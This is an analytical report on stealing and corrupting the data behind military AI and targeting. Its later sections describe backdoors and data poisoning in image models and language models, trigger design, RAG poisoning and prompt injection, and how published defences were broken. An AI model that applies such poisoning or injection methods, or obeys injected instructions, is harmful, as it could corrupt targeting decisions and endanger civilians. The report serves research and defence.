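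Cybersecurity agencies in five countries analysed a set of these tools in NCSC's *Infamous Chisel* (2023). Once a day, the malware copied documents, photographs, contact lists and the message databases of apps such as Signal and Telegram, along with data from Ukrainian military apps. It also collected GPS information, scanned the local network for other devices every two days, and gave the hackers remote access to the tablet.

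The malware searched for configuration files far more often, every ten minutes. Such files can contain server addresses and login details, which may be why the hackers wanted them so quickly. To keep running, the malware needed someone with full control of the tablet to replace part of its operating system, because it could not do this itself, and that fits the SBU's account of captured devices.

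It is less clear how much the hackers obtained. The SBU said it had prevented them from reaching sensitive information. But Ukrainska Pravda (2023), drawing on CNN, reported that the SBU had blocked only some of the attempts, and that the malware was also designed to steal data soldiers' devices sent to the Starlink satellite network. The five-country analysis describes what the malware could collect but does not establish what it took.

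### Messages from captured phones

Enemy positions stored on a captured tablet may be out of date within hours. A working account is more useful because it keeps receiving new data. Sandworm has exploited this with Signal accounts on captured phones. Signal encrypts messages so that they can be read only on the sender's and recipients' devices.

A Signal user can link a second device, such as a laptop, to their account, and new messages then go to both devices. Someone who captures an unlocked phone can therefore link the account to their own computer and read new messages without breaking any encryption. If the phone's owner belonged to their unit's group chat, the captor can follow that chat until another member removes the account.

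*Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), a report from Google's threat researchers, described growing Russian efforts to take over Signal accounts. According to CyberScoop, the hacking group Sandworm had enabled Russian troops to link accounts on captured devices to its own servers. Google's researchers also found a Russian-language website with instructions for linking Signal or Telegram accounts this way. Black told Computer Weekly that troops were probably using it to send captured messages back to military intelligence. RUSI's *Russia's Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine's Frontlines* adds that the hackers had equipped soldiers to start collecting data from devices on their own. These reports all rely on the same group of researchers, so they do not confirm one another.

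Russian hackers also take over accounts remotely by tricking people into scanning a code that links their accounts to the hackers' device. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* cites American agencies that listed military personnel among the main targets of Russian account theft in 2026.

### Attacks in 2026

In February 2026, Google described a new round of attacks on Ukrainian soldiers (The Hacker News, 2026). One Android program, STALECOOKIE, was disguised as Delta and stole browser cookies. After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a cookie and accepts it as proof of identity for some time. A thief who copies the cookie may not need the password or the code sent to the user's phone.

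Another program, GALLGRAB, copied files and contacts and possibly encrypted data from battlefield apps. A third posed as an update for Kropyva, a Ukrainian combat control system. One group impersonated a Ukrainian military AI company with a fake website that spread password-stealing malware. Google's findings concern soldiers' phones and accounts rather than attacks on AI models.

Ukrainians have attacked Russian battlefield software too. In June, hackers reportedly broke into Glaz/Groza, which Russian forces use for combat control, and found internal documents and a support network on Telegram (Udinmwen, 2026, *Military software linked to Russian battlefield operations hacked*).

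On 18 November 2026, a pro-Russian hacker called PalachPro claimed to have hacked Delta. The data supposedly included unit code names and deployment locations, crew lists, call signs, email addresses and phone numbers, according to *Хакер заявил о взломе военной системы ВСУ* (2026), a report on the Russian news site Infox.ru. No independent source has confirmed this. Hackers have good reasons to exaggerate, and a list of names and call signs could also come from one soldier's stolen account or an older leak.

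A week later, Germany was set to become the first NATO country to use Delta. It will adapt the software and help develop it but won't receive Ukraine's combat data, according to *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (Mukhina, 2026). Without that data, a break-in at a German office shouldn't expose Ukrainian positions, but a flaw in the shared code could still endanger both countries.

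### Lavender

The Ukrainian cases mostly concern maps, messages and passwords. The most detailed public account of an AI system that marks people as targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

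By their account, engineers trained Lavender on data about known members, and the system then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's population for similar patterns. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often could raise the score. One officer said the training data had included civil defence workers, which would have led the model to classify similar people as militants.

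Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. According to the officers, the army checked a few hundred of its results by hand, found about 90% of them correct and approved the system for wide use. At that rate:

37,000 × 10% = 3,700 people wrongly marked

This estimate is uncertain partly because the sample was small. If the army checked 300 people, chance alone could put the true number between about 2,400 and 5,000. The definition of a militant could affect the estimate even more, and the officers said it had changed during the war. They also said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

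The Israeli army replied that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about terminology, since a database can contain a model that scores people. The more serious disagreement is over whether the human check could catch mistakes, and the officers' account of this is more specific than the army's.

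No theft of Lavender's data is publicly known, so what an enemy could do with it must be inferred from the system's reported design and from thefts of other data.

### Intercepted calls in Microsoft's cloud

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had kept recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Some of their sources said the recordings had helped the army find targets in Gaza. About 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio, was stored in the Netherlands by July 2025, with a smaller amount in Ireland.

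In May 2025, before this report, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It ordered a new review in August, and in September it said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including Israel's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry. It said it had not looked at the customer's data. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first report.

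These recordings were raw material for intelligence, and it is not publicly known whether Lavender used them. Nor is there any public evidence that an outsider stole them. Copying the full 11,500 terabytes over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second would take:

11,500 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second ≈ 9.2 million seconds, or 106 days

Microsoft or the army would probably notice a theft of the audio. Transcribing the recordings with AI makes them far easier to search, but also far easier to steal, because text is much smaller than audio. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute comes to about 54 kilobytes, so transcripts of all 200 million hours would fill about 11 terabytes, which a thief could copy in under three hours.

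### What a stolen target list reveals

Thieves and armies have used other personal data in some of the ways they could use a stolen target list. In the table, "documented" means public evidence shows someone using personal data this way, "attempted" means someone tried but they failed or the result is unknown, and "argued" means the case rests on reasoning alone.

| Use of the data | Status | Closest example |
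|---|---|---|
| Warning people who are on the list | Argued | None public |
| Finding members whom the list misses | Argued | None public |
| Identifying informers and tapped phones | Attempted | Taliban study of leaked American files, 2010 |
| Learning what raises a score | Argued | None public |
| Seeing where an army is looking | Attempted | Militants' recordings of Predator video |
| Locating troops | Attempted | Malware on Ukrainian phones and tablets |
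| Retaliating against individuals | Documented | Taliban use of Afghan staff records |
| Exposing soldiers' identities | Documented | Ukraine's list of Russian soldiers, 2022 |
| Blackmail and recruitment | Attempted by outsiders | Approaches to Uyghurs in Syria |
| Propaganda | Documented | Photographs sent to families of dead Russians |

An armed group that obtained a list like Lavender's could compare it with its own membership. Suppose that the group has 40,000 members, a number invented for the example, and that 90% of the 37,000 people on the list really belong to it:

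37,000 × 90% = 33,300 members on the list

40,000 − 33,300 = 6,700 members not on it

The 33,300 members on the list can go into hiding. The 6,700 members who aren't on it may be more useful to the group, because it now knows they can carry messages or rent a flat without attracting attention. The other 3,700 people on the list aren't members. They could save themselves if someone warned them, but the group might not warn them if it wanted to keep the theft secret.

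The need to keep the theft secret limits how much the group can use the list. If thousands of people go into hiding in one night, the army will guess that it has lost the data and change its methods, so a careful group might protect only a few commanders. Hiding may also backfire, since changing phones and addresses reportedly raises a person's Lavender score.

If an entry quotes a phone call, the enemy can also infer that one of the two phones, or the connection between them, was probably under surveillance. Informers are harder to find, but the enemy can look for them by comparing several entries. Suppose the list contains three secrets, which 12, 9 and 8 people knew. If only one person knew all three, that person is the obvious suspect. They may be innocent, because a microphone could have picked up all three secrets, but an armed group might kill the suspect anyway.

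The Taliban said in 2010 that they would study the American war files published by WikiLeaks to find informers. The general who led the Pentagon's review of the damage testified in 2013 that he knew of no one named in the files whom the Taliban had killed as a result. His testimony is reassuring, but it covers only one leak of written reports, and investigators can't easily identify every murdered informer in a country at war.

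Scores would help the enemy to work out what the model treats as suspicious. A simple scoring model adds up points for each kind of behaviour:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x records a behaviour, such as the number of phones a person used in a year, and each w is that behaviour's weight in the model. The enemy knows how its own members behave. If two of them behaved much alike, but one changed phones three more times and scored 15 points higher, each change added about five points. With thousands of entries, the enemy could estimate many weights at once by regression, a standard statistical method. A complex model is harder to work out, and the army can retrain it, but militants can't easily give up every behaviour that the model scores.

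An enemy can also use the list to find where an army has few sources. It knows where its own members are, so it can tell whether a district has few entries because the army has few sources there or because few militants are there. If the list includes 500 of its 600 members in one district and 40 of its 400 in another, the army has identified 83% of them in the first and 10% in the second. The second would be a better place to hide a commander or a weapons store.

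The information on the list loses its value at different speeds. The position of a moving vehicle may be useless within hours, a phone number may stay useful for months, and names and family ties can remain dangerous for decades.

### Retaliation, exposure, blackmail and propaganda

The systems that hold an army's target list also record who wrote an entry, who approved the strike and which unit carried it out. An enemy could use these details to hunt for the people responsible.

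In July 2023, a gunman in Krasnodar shot dead Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander who was out jogging. Ukrainian media had connected him to a missile attack on the city of Vinnytsia. He had posted his runs on the fitness app Strava, and his personal details were on Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian website that lists people it considers enemies. It isn't known whether the killer used either source. There is stronger evidence that the Taliban used captured staff records to find people in Afghanistan.

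An enemy can use soldiers' personal data to expose them publicly without killing them. In April 2022, Ukraine's military intelligence published the names, ranks and passport details of members of a Russian brigade that it accused of war crimes in Bucha. Publishing such details may help prosecutors and discourage other soldiers, but a list of everyone in a brigade also includes people who committed no crime. If PalachPro's claim about Delta is true, Russia could do the same to Ukrainian soldiers.

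The secrets needed for blackmail might appear only in a target list's supporting data. In 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200 signed a public letter objecting to how Israel used intelligence on Palestinians. Some said that it collected information about people's sexuality, health and money troubles to pressure them into becoming informers. In 2025, some of The Guardian's sources also said that intelligence from the stored calls had been used for blackmail in the West Bank. These accounts describe blackmail by the army that collected the data, but a thief with a copy could use the same secrets.

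A Chinese operation tried something similar with data from chat groups. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the operators used Claude, the American company's AI model, to profile Uyghurs in Syria, including some who had joined the new Syrian army. They looked for people with money problems or relatives in Xinjiang whom the Chinese authorities could threaten. They then tried to recruit people with access to the Uyghur units and offered some of them payment. Anthropic thought, with low confidence, that the operators were contractors for Chinese state security.

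Face recognition has also been used for propaganda. Wood and colleagues note that Clearview AI, an American company that claims to have collected 2 billion images from Russian social media, offered its software to Ukraine. The Washington Post reported in April 2022 that Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers. Volunteers said they had used the results to contact the families of 582 dead soldiers, in some cases sending photographs of the bodies. They hoped to turn Russians against the war, but the messages may just as easily have made the families hate Ukraine.

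Propaganda can also be a way to collect data. In 2024, a suspected Russian operation posed as a Ukrainian group called Civil Defense and offered software for avoiding military recruiters. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Hybrid Russian Espionage and Influence Campaign Aims to Compromise Ukrainian Military Recruits* (2024) found that the operation spread messages against mobilisation, which could discourage potential recruits, and that the software installed malware that could spy on them.

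### Using AI to exploit the data

A thief who takes a large amount of data has to find the useful part. If the average message is 50 kilobytes, 200 gigabytes of stolen email contains 4 million messages. An analyst who spent a minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 33 years to read them all. A language model can sort and translate them in days or less, so thefts once too large to exploit may now be worthwhile.

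Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that did this in 2026. The group attacked government and military organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe and used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It copied all the email of at least two makers of drone components. It also took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and turned off read receipts so the owners would not notice.

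The same group stole a software development kit for a drone's vision system. It spent several days taking the system apart and learned its design, parts and suppliers. This is one of the few public cases in which thieves obtained part of a military AI system rather than related data. Russia might use the design to copy the system or find ways to fool it, though Anthropic doesn't report that Russia has done either.

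AI can also add detail to an existing target list. Anthropic found an operation linked to Iran that used Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The operators started with a list of names and built a tool that searched public sources for more about each person. A stolen list of names and phone numbers would be good input for such a tool.

Probasco and Bresnick cite Anthropic's report for Iran's reported use of commercial AI to find American bases, but the closest case in the report concerns ships. An operator linked to Iran used Claude to write "targeting handbooks" on US naval forces in the region. The material included ship and aircraft transponder codes, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, a list of public websites that revealed naval movements, and a roster of American personnel that the operator had compiled from the captions of public military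 photographs.

None of this data was secret, so better security for military databases would not have stopped the operation. Anthropic banned the account and informed the authorities. It does not report that Iran used the handbooks in any attack, so they are evidence of an attempt to guide strikes with commercial AI, not proof that it has guided one.

Anthropic can see what people ask its models to do, so it is a good source on their intentions, but it usually can't see what they do with the answers. It also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches misuse. Banning an account may not achieve much, because the operator can create another or run an open model on their own computers.

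Companies also sell tools of this kind. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chinese firms were marketing AI tools for military intelligence. The industry has long drawn on public sources such as flight trackers, shipping data and satellite images. American officials and experts disagreed about whether the tools were a real threat and whether US adversaries were using them. A firm's advertisement is poor evidence that its product can find a moving ship. But an enemy could combine a stolen list of names, units or phone numbers with this public data, and would then need the tool only to narrow the search.

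## Corrupting the data behind targeting decisions, 2017 to 2026

An army that learns an enemy has copied its target list can change its plans. But if the enemy alters the list and nobody notices, the army keeps using it and may attack whomever the enemy chose.

Tampering does damage even after the army discovers it. Suppose that an army finds out someone has altered 50 of the 37,000 entries on a list, but can't tell which 50. If a proper recheck takes an hour per entry and an analyst works 2,000 hours a year:

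37,000 ÷ 2,000 = 18.5 years of work for one analyst

Until the recheck is finished, the army has to stop using the list or use it knowing that some entries are false. Theft can still be worse than alteration for permanent data such as iris scans, because an army can restore an altered record from a backup.

An attacker can corrupt the data used to train a model, the stored watchlist, what the sensors detect, or the documents given to a language model. Almost all the public evidence comes from experiments on civilian models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list poisoned data and misleading inputs among the failures that researchers have observed in experiments and that could plausibly affect military decision support. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered poisoned models in its own systems.

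### Hidden triggers in training data

Data poisoning can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed this in *BadNets* with a model that classifies American road signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, to the training data and labelled them falsely. The trained model lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs, but it classified more than 90% of the stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs. It also misread a real stop sign that had a Post-it on it, with 95% confidence.

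The attack exploits the way buyers test models. Gu and colleagues assume that a buyer keeps some pictures back and accepts the model if its accuracy on them reaches a target, a*. The attacker therefore wants both of these to be true:

accuracy on the buyer's pictures ≥ a*

answer(picture + trigger) = the attacker's choice

The model passes the buyer's tests because the test pictures don't contain the trigger. On a battlefield, the trigger might be a painted mark that makes the enemy's drones classify a missile launcher as a lorry.

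Retraining may not remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their model on Swedish signs, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average whenever the trigger was in the picture. An army that adapts a downloaded model could inherit a backdoor in the same way.

Engineers also compress models to fit them onto drones and other edge devices. Smith and Ingram describe research in which the small errors caused by compression act as the trigger, so the full-size model can pass its tests while the copy on the drone misbehaves. Testing the compressed copy is the obvious remedy and takes little effort.

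### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models learned from poisoned documents to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

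In these experiments, 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or pieces of words, and the largest model trained on 260 billion:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. More training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

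Gibberish is easy to plant and measure. It is less certain that 250 documents could teach a model something subtle, such as playing down reports about one military unit, or that 250 would be enough for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* also found an attack that depends on the share of poisoned data. The attack taught models to praise Catholicism when a user mentioned Ronald Reagan, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. For models that link pictures with text, *Perturb and Recover* (2026) cites evidence that poisoning 0.01% of the data can be enough, or 1,000 pictures in a set of 10 million.

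Attackers can corrupt training data without breaking into a system by placing false material where a developer will collect it. INSS, an Israeli security research institute, points to manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures used to train models. It also describes the Pravda Network, a group of Russian-linked websites whose content has entered Wikipedia in several languages and may then reach language models. These cases show that attackers can get false material into public sources, but not that any of it has changed a military decision.

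### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen the poison's effect instead of diluting it. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else.

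The likely explanation is that poisoned data alone doesn't show the model whether German goes with number lists or with Michael. The clean lists settle this, because they are number lists without Michael and without the influence of German. Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

L is how strongly the trigger produces the hidden behaviour, p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for data that matches the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to connecting the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples, this gives:

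No clean data: 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%

100,000 matching clean examples: 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%

The second result is close to the measured 72%, but they chose the constants for illustration, so this doesn't confirm the formula.

Another of their experiments is closer to target recognition. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained model then mistook 9.8% of patched digits other than 7 for a 7. When the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%, while the model almost never made this mistake on digits without the patch. Adding the same number of clean pictures of other digits instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast between clean and patched pictures of the same digits rather than from the amount of data added.

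This is a problem for an army that buys data. Its engineers might train a test model on the supplier's pictures, find nothing wrong, and then complete the attack themselves by mixing in their own clean pictures, so they should also test the mixture. The experiments used two small language models and a very small image classifier. The clean data usually had to resemble the poison closely for the attack to work, and when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German backdoor disappeared.

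### Altered watchlists

An attacker who can edit a watchlist can add or delete people, change the instruction on an entry from "question" to "detain", or swap two people's biometric templates, all without touching the model. An analyst who opens a record with a swapped template sees only numbers and can't tell that it belongs to someone else. The guard at the gate then gets an incorrect record even though the model matched the biometrics correctly.

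No public experiment has tested an altered military watchlist. The uncertain part of such an attack is getting in, which is ordinary hacking. Smith and Ingram point out that an intruder may also want to flood a system with false positives. If someone added 100 harmless people who cross a checkpoint every day to the watchlist, guards would get at least 100 false alarms a day and might soon start waving people through.

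Offline scanners will also keep using the altered list until they reconnect, even after the army has corrected the central copy.

### What the sensors see

Deceiving sensors is much older than modern AI. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the system "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground". The security scholar Kunertova argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, only more room for human error. The Laos case supports this argument for sensors. The argument fits backdoors less well, because a backdoor is activated by a signal the enemy chose, and older deceptions such as camouflage nets involve no such signal.

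With modern image recognition, an attacker can calculate the disguise for an evasion attack, which involves no tampering with the model itself. A standard method, which Smith and Ingram describe, measures how each pixel affects the model's error and moves them all slightly in the harmful direction:

doctored picture = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ error)

Here x is the original picture, ∇ₓ is the slope of the error with respect to each pixel, and ε is a number small enough that people don't notice the change. In one well-known example, the model classified an altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich.

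This calculation requires a copy of the model, although other methods work by sending the model many pictures and recording its answers. An enemy usually can't edit the pictures inside an army's drone, so it has to put something in front of the camera that works from different distances and angles, in rain and in poor light. Success on a computer is therefore weak evidence that a disguise will work in the field.

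### Documents that a language model reads

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The data given to such a model can therefore affect which targets a commander sees.

If the model searches a database for its answers, an attacker can plant a passage close in meaning to a question the staff will probably ask, so that the search finds it. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five false passages per question to databases of millions of texts, and the models gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. So few passages could have this effect because the model reads only the handful that the search returns.

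Prompt injection puts instructions, rather than false facts, in the text a model reads. A planted report might contain an instruction to leave a certain village out of the summary. This can work because a language model receives its user's request and the retrieved documents as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish which parts it should obey. Smith and Ingram mention a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have allowed retrieved documents to cause a data leak.

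Both attacks require the attacker to get text into the database. That is difficult on a closed network, but intelligence agencies collect what their enemies write. A militia that expects soldiers to search its captured phones could leave a document on one for a model to read.

Developers have tried to train models to ignore such instructions and to filter them out. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Restricting what the model can do is more dependable. If it can't edit the target list or send data anywhere, an injected instruction can only distort its answer, though that could still mislead a commander. Smith and Ingram recommend limiting all automation in systems that act on their own.

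### GARD and SABER

The United States has run two research programmes on these attacks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) after researchers altered a stop sign so that a model read it as a 45 mph speed limit (DARPA 2019). Existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and GARD aimed to find defences that worked against broad categories of attack.

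GARD mostly published testing tools. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can try a defence against known attacks under repeatable conditions. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers evasion, poisoning, the copying of models and the extraction of personal data. GARD also released pictures of real printed patches that fool object detectors, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). DOT&E reports that researchers from IBM, Google, MITRE, Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago contributed, and that the programme also published training material. According to DefenseScoop (2024), GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and DARPA gave some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

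SABER moves the tests from the laboratory to vehicles. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that earlier researchers mostly had full control of the data and could see inside the model. An enemy may have neither advantage. The programme, which was planned to last 24 months, is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* gives the schedule as four months of planning, nine months of exercises against self-driving ground vehicles, then similar exercises against drones and a final stage for writing up the methods.

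The red team can't rely on fooling one camera, because the ground vehicles carry cameras and laser scanners and the drone carries ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) therefore tells applicants to consider effects on several sensors. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that researchers had concentrated too much on the model and too little on sensors, data pipelines and communication links.

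Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract. No results from the exercises appear to be public. DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The programme tests vehicles, so even good results would reveal little about watchlists and call records.

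### How three false calls could mark an innocent person

In this invented example, an army scores phone users by their contact with people already on its target list. It uses 90 days of call records and the number of new phones each person bought in the past year:

score = 12 × listed people called + 2 × calls with them + 8 × new phones

Anyone who scores 60 or more goes to an analyst as a suspected militant. A pharmacist has had three calls with one listed man, who is a customer, and has bought one new phone:

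12 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 26

An attacker then adds three false records, each showing a call between the pharmacist and a different listed person:

12 × 4 + 2 × 6 + 8 × 1 = 68

The pharmacist is now a suspect. The attacker hasn't touched the formula, the threshold or the target list, and the calculation is correct.

| Check | Would it catch the false calls? |
|---|---|
| Testing the scoring model | No, because it works as designed |
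| Checking digital signatures on the records | Only if the attacker added the calls after the phone company signed its log |
| Looking for each call in the other phone company's log | Yes, unless both people use the same company or the attacker forged both logs |
| Showing an analyst the score and the contacts | Probably not, because four listed contacts look convincing |

The second phone company's log is the most useful check because a real call normally leaves a record at both ends. Some genuine calls will also lack a second record. If this happens to 2% of them, independently, the chance that three genuine calls would all lack one is:

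0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008, or 8 in a million

Gaps tend to cluster, for instance when a server fails, so the real chance is higher. Three missing records justify an investigation but don't prove an attack. In the meantime, the system can recalculate the score without the unconfirmed calls, which returns the pharmacist's score to 26.

### The case for poisoning an enemy's data

A military can also corrupt data to attack an enemy's AI. Bresnick and Probasco argue that the growth of AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy, with potentially profound effects on civilian uses of data. Armies and civilians often rely on the same maps, shipping records and phone networks, so a map falsified to mislead an army may also mislead ambulance drivers.

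In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should covertly poison Chinese and Russian military AI before any war, so that it misidentifies American vehicles or misreads the battlefield. Poisoning a model takes fewer resources than finding and removing the poison. An enemy that only suspects poisoning may stop trusting its models and return to slower human methods. American law would require a presidential finding and notice to Congress for such covert action.

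International law probably leaves some room for corrupting an adversary's data. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen think it is unlikely to count as a use of force if the United States poisons the data China uses to develop AI. It might still be an unlawful intervention if the United States meant to coerce China in matters China is entitled to decide for itself. They say they are not advocating such attacks.

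### Objections to poisoning

Poisoning only the enemy's models requires data that is hard to reach. Armies keep much of their training data on closed networks, and Conti concedes that the surest method, recruiting one of the enemy's AI engineers, is also the hardest and riskiest. Poisoned data is easier to plant on public websites, but it is then hard to confine to the enemy, because anyone's model can absorb it, including American and civilian ones.

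The danger to civilians is the most serious objection. Conti proposes to address it by designing triggers that work only in defined military situations. The digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues only partly supports this approach. The backdoor almost never activated without the patch, but with it the model also misread digits that had never carried the patch in training. An attacker can't easily test a poisoned model inside an enemy's army for unintended effects like these.

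Even a backdoor that works as intended could endanger civilians. Suppose a backdoor makes an enemy's drones classify American armoured vehicles as buses. Once the enemy notices, its soldiers have a reason to distrust the label "bus" and may fire on real buses. Conti recognises that an enemy may keep using a corrupted system if it is still destructive, and may blame the United States for civilian deaths. But Conti understates the problem by treating this blame mainly as a matter of reputation, since the blame would be partly deserved if American data poisoning caused the error.

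Retaliation is also likely, and Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. China and Russia are already working on countermeasures, such as checking where data came from and watching models for odd behaviour. The argument for poisoning is strongest for a narrow wartime attack on a purely military model, and much weaker for a peacetime campaign through public data.

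### Signed records and tracked origin

A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered a record. The device or office that creates the record signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If an attacker later changes a name or a template, the check fails.

Signing each record separately doesn't reveal deletions, but linking the records does. The system computes a hash, a short code, for each record from its contents and the previous code:

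hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If someone removes one record, all the later codes change. An auditor can detect the removal by comparing the latest code with a copy stored elsewhere.

A signature doesn't show that a record is true. If a phone company's log already contains false calls, the company will sign them along with the real ones. An enemy who captures a working scanner might enrol people under false names and produce valid signatures until the army cancels that scanner's key. Smith and Ingram recommend signatures and checksums for downloaded models, but these show only that a file is the one the supplier released, so they can't detect a backdoor the supplier put there.

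Tracking where data came from helps once someone discovers a bad source. If each entry lists the records behind it, the army can find and recalculate every score that relied on data from a hacked phone company. INSS wants agencies to require this tracking when developers first create datasets and models, rather than at deployment.

This works well for databases and poorly for trained models, because nobody can simply remove one source from a finished model. *Perturb and Recover* calls retraining large image-and-text models from scratch infeasible because of the cost, and instead tries to clean them with a small set of trusted data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as its standard templates, before mixing datasets, which would remove possible triggers, but they haven't tested this.

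### Independent sources

Comparing sources can expose a false record or a fooled sensor. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tests a way to spot attacks on systems that share sensor data, where an attacker may report objects that don't exist or erase ones that do. The method distinguished attacks from normal behaviour better when the attacker tampered with three objects than with one. A single false target may be all an attacker needs, so a careful attacker would change as little as possible to avoid detection.

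Sources also have to be independent. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of corrupting each of two independent sources, the chance of corrupting both is 1 in 10,000. The chance stays at 1 in 100 if both sources copy the same intelligence report, even though the commander sees two confirmations. INSS warns that analysts and AI models increasingly learn from the same public material, so an analyst may confirm a model's mistake after reading the same false page. Checking a second source also takes time, which may let a real target escape.

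### Tests for hidden triggers

Engineers can look for suspicious examples before or during training. *DIFT*, for instance, flags possible poison early in training by looking for abnormal patterns in how the model represents its examples, then uses the flagged examples to help remove the backdoor. INSS considers detection weak overall because attackers can make poisoned data look valid and thorough model audits are expensive.

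Random testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one picture in a million, the chance of meeting it in 10,000 random test pictures is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A red team can better test defenders by planting its own backdoors and checking whether the defenders find them. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the government run such exercises at leading AI companies. The model is Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. *AI Integrity* notes that it is unclear how to test for poisoned data in the huge datasets that language models first learn from.

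### Human checks

The person who approves the strike is the last check. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Cooper also praised AI tools for turning processes that took hours or days into seconds. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless someone ensures that the person approving the strike has time to decide.

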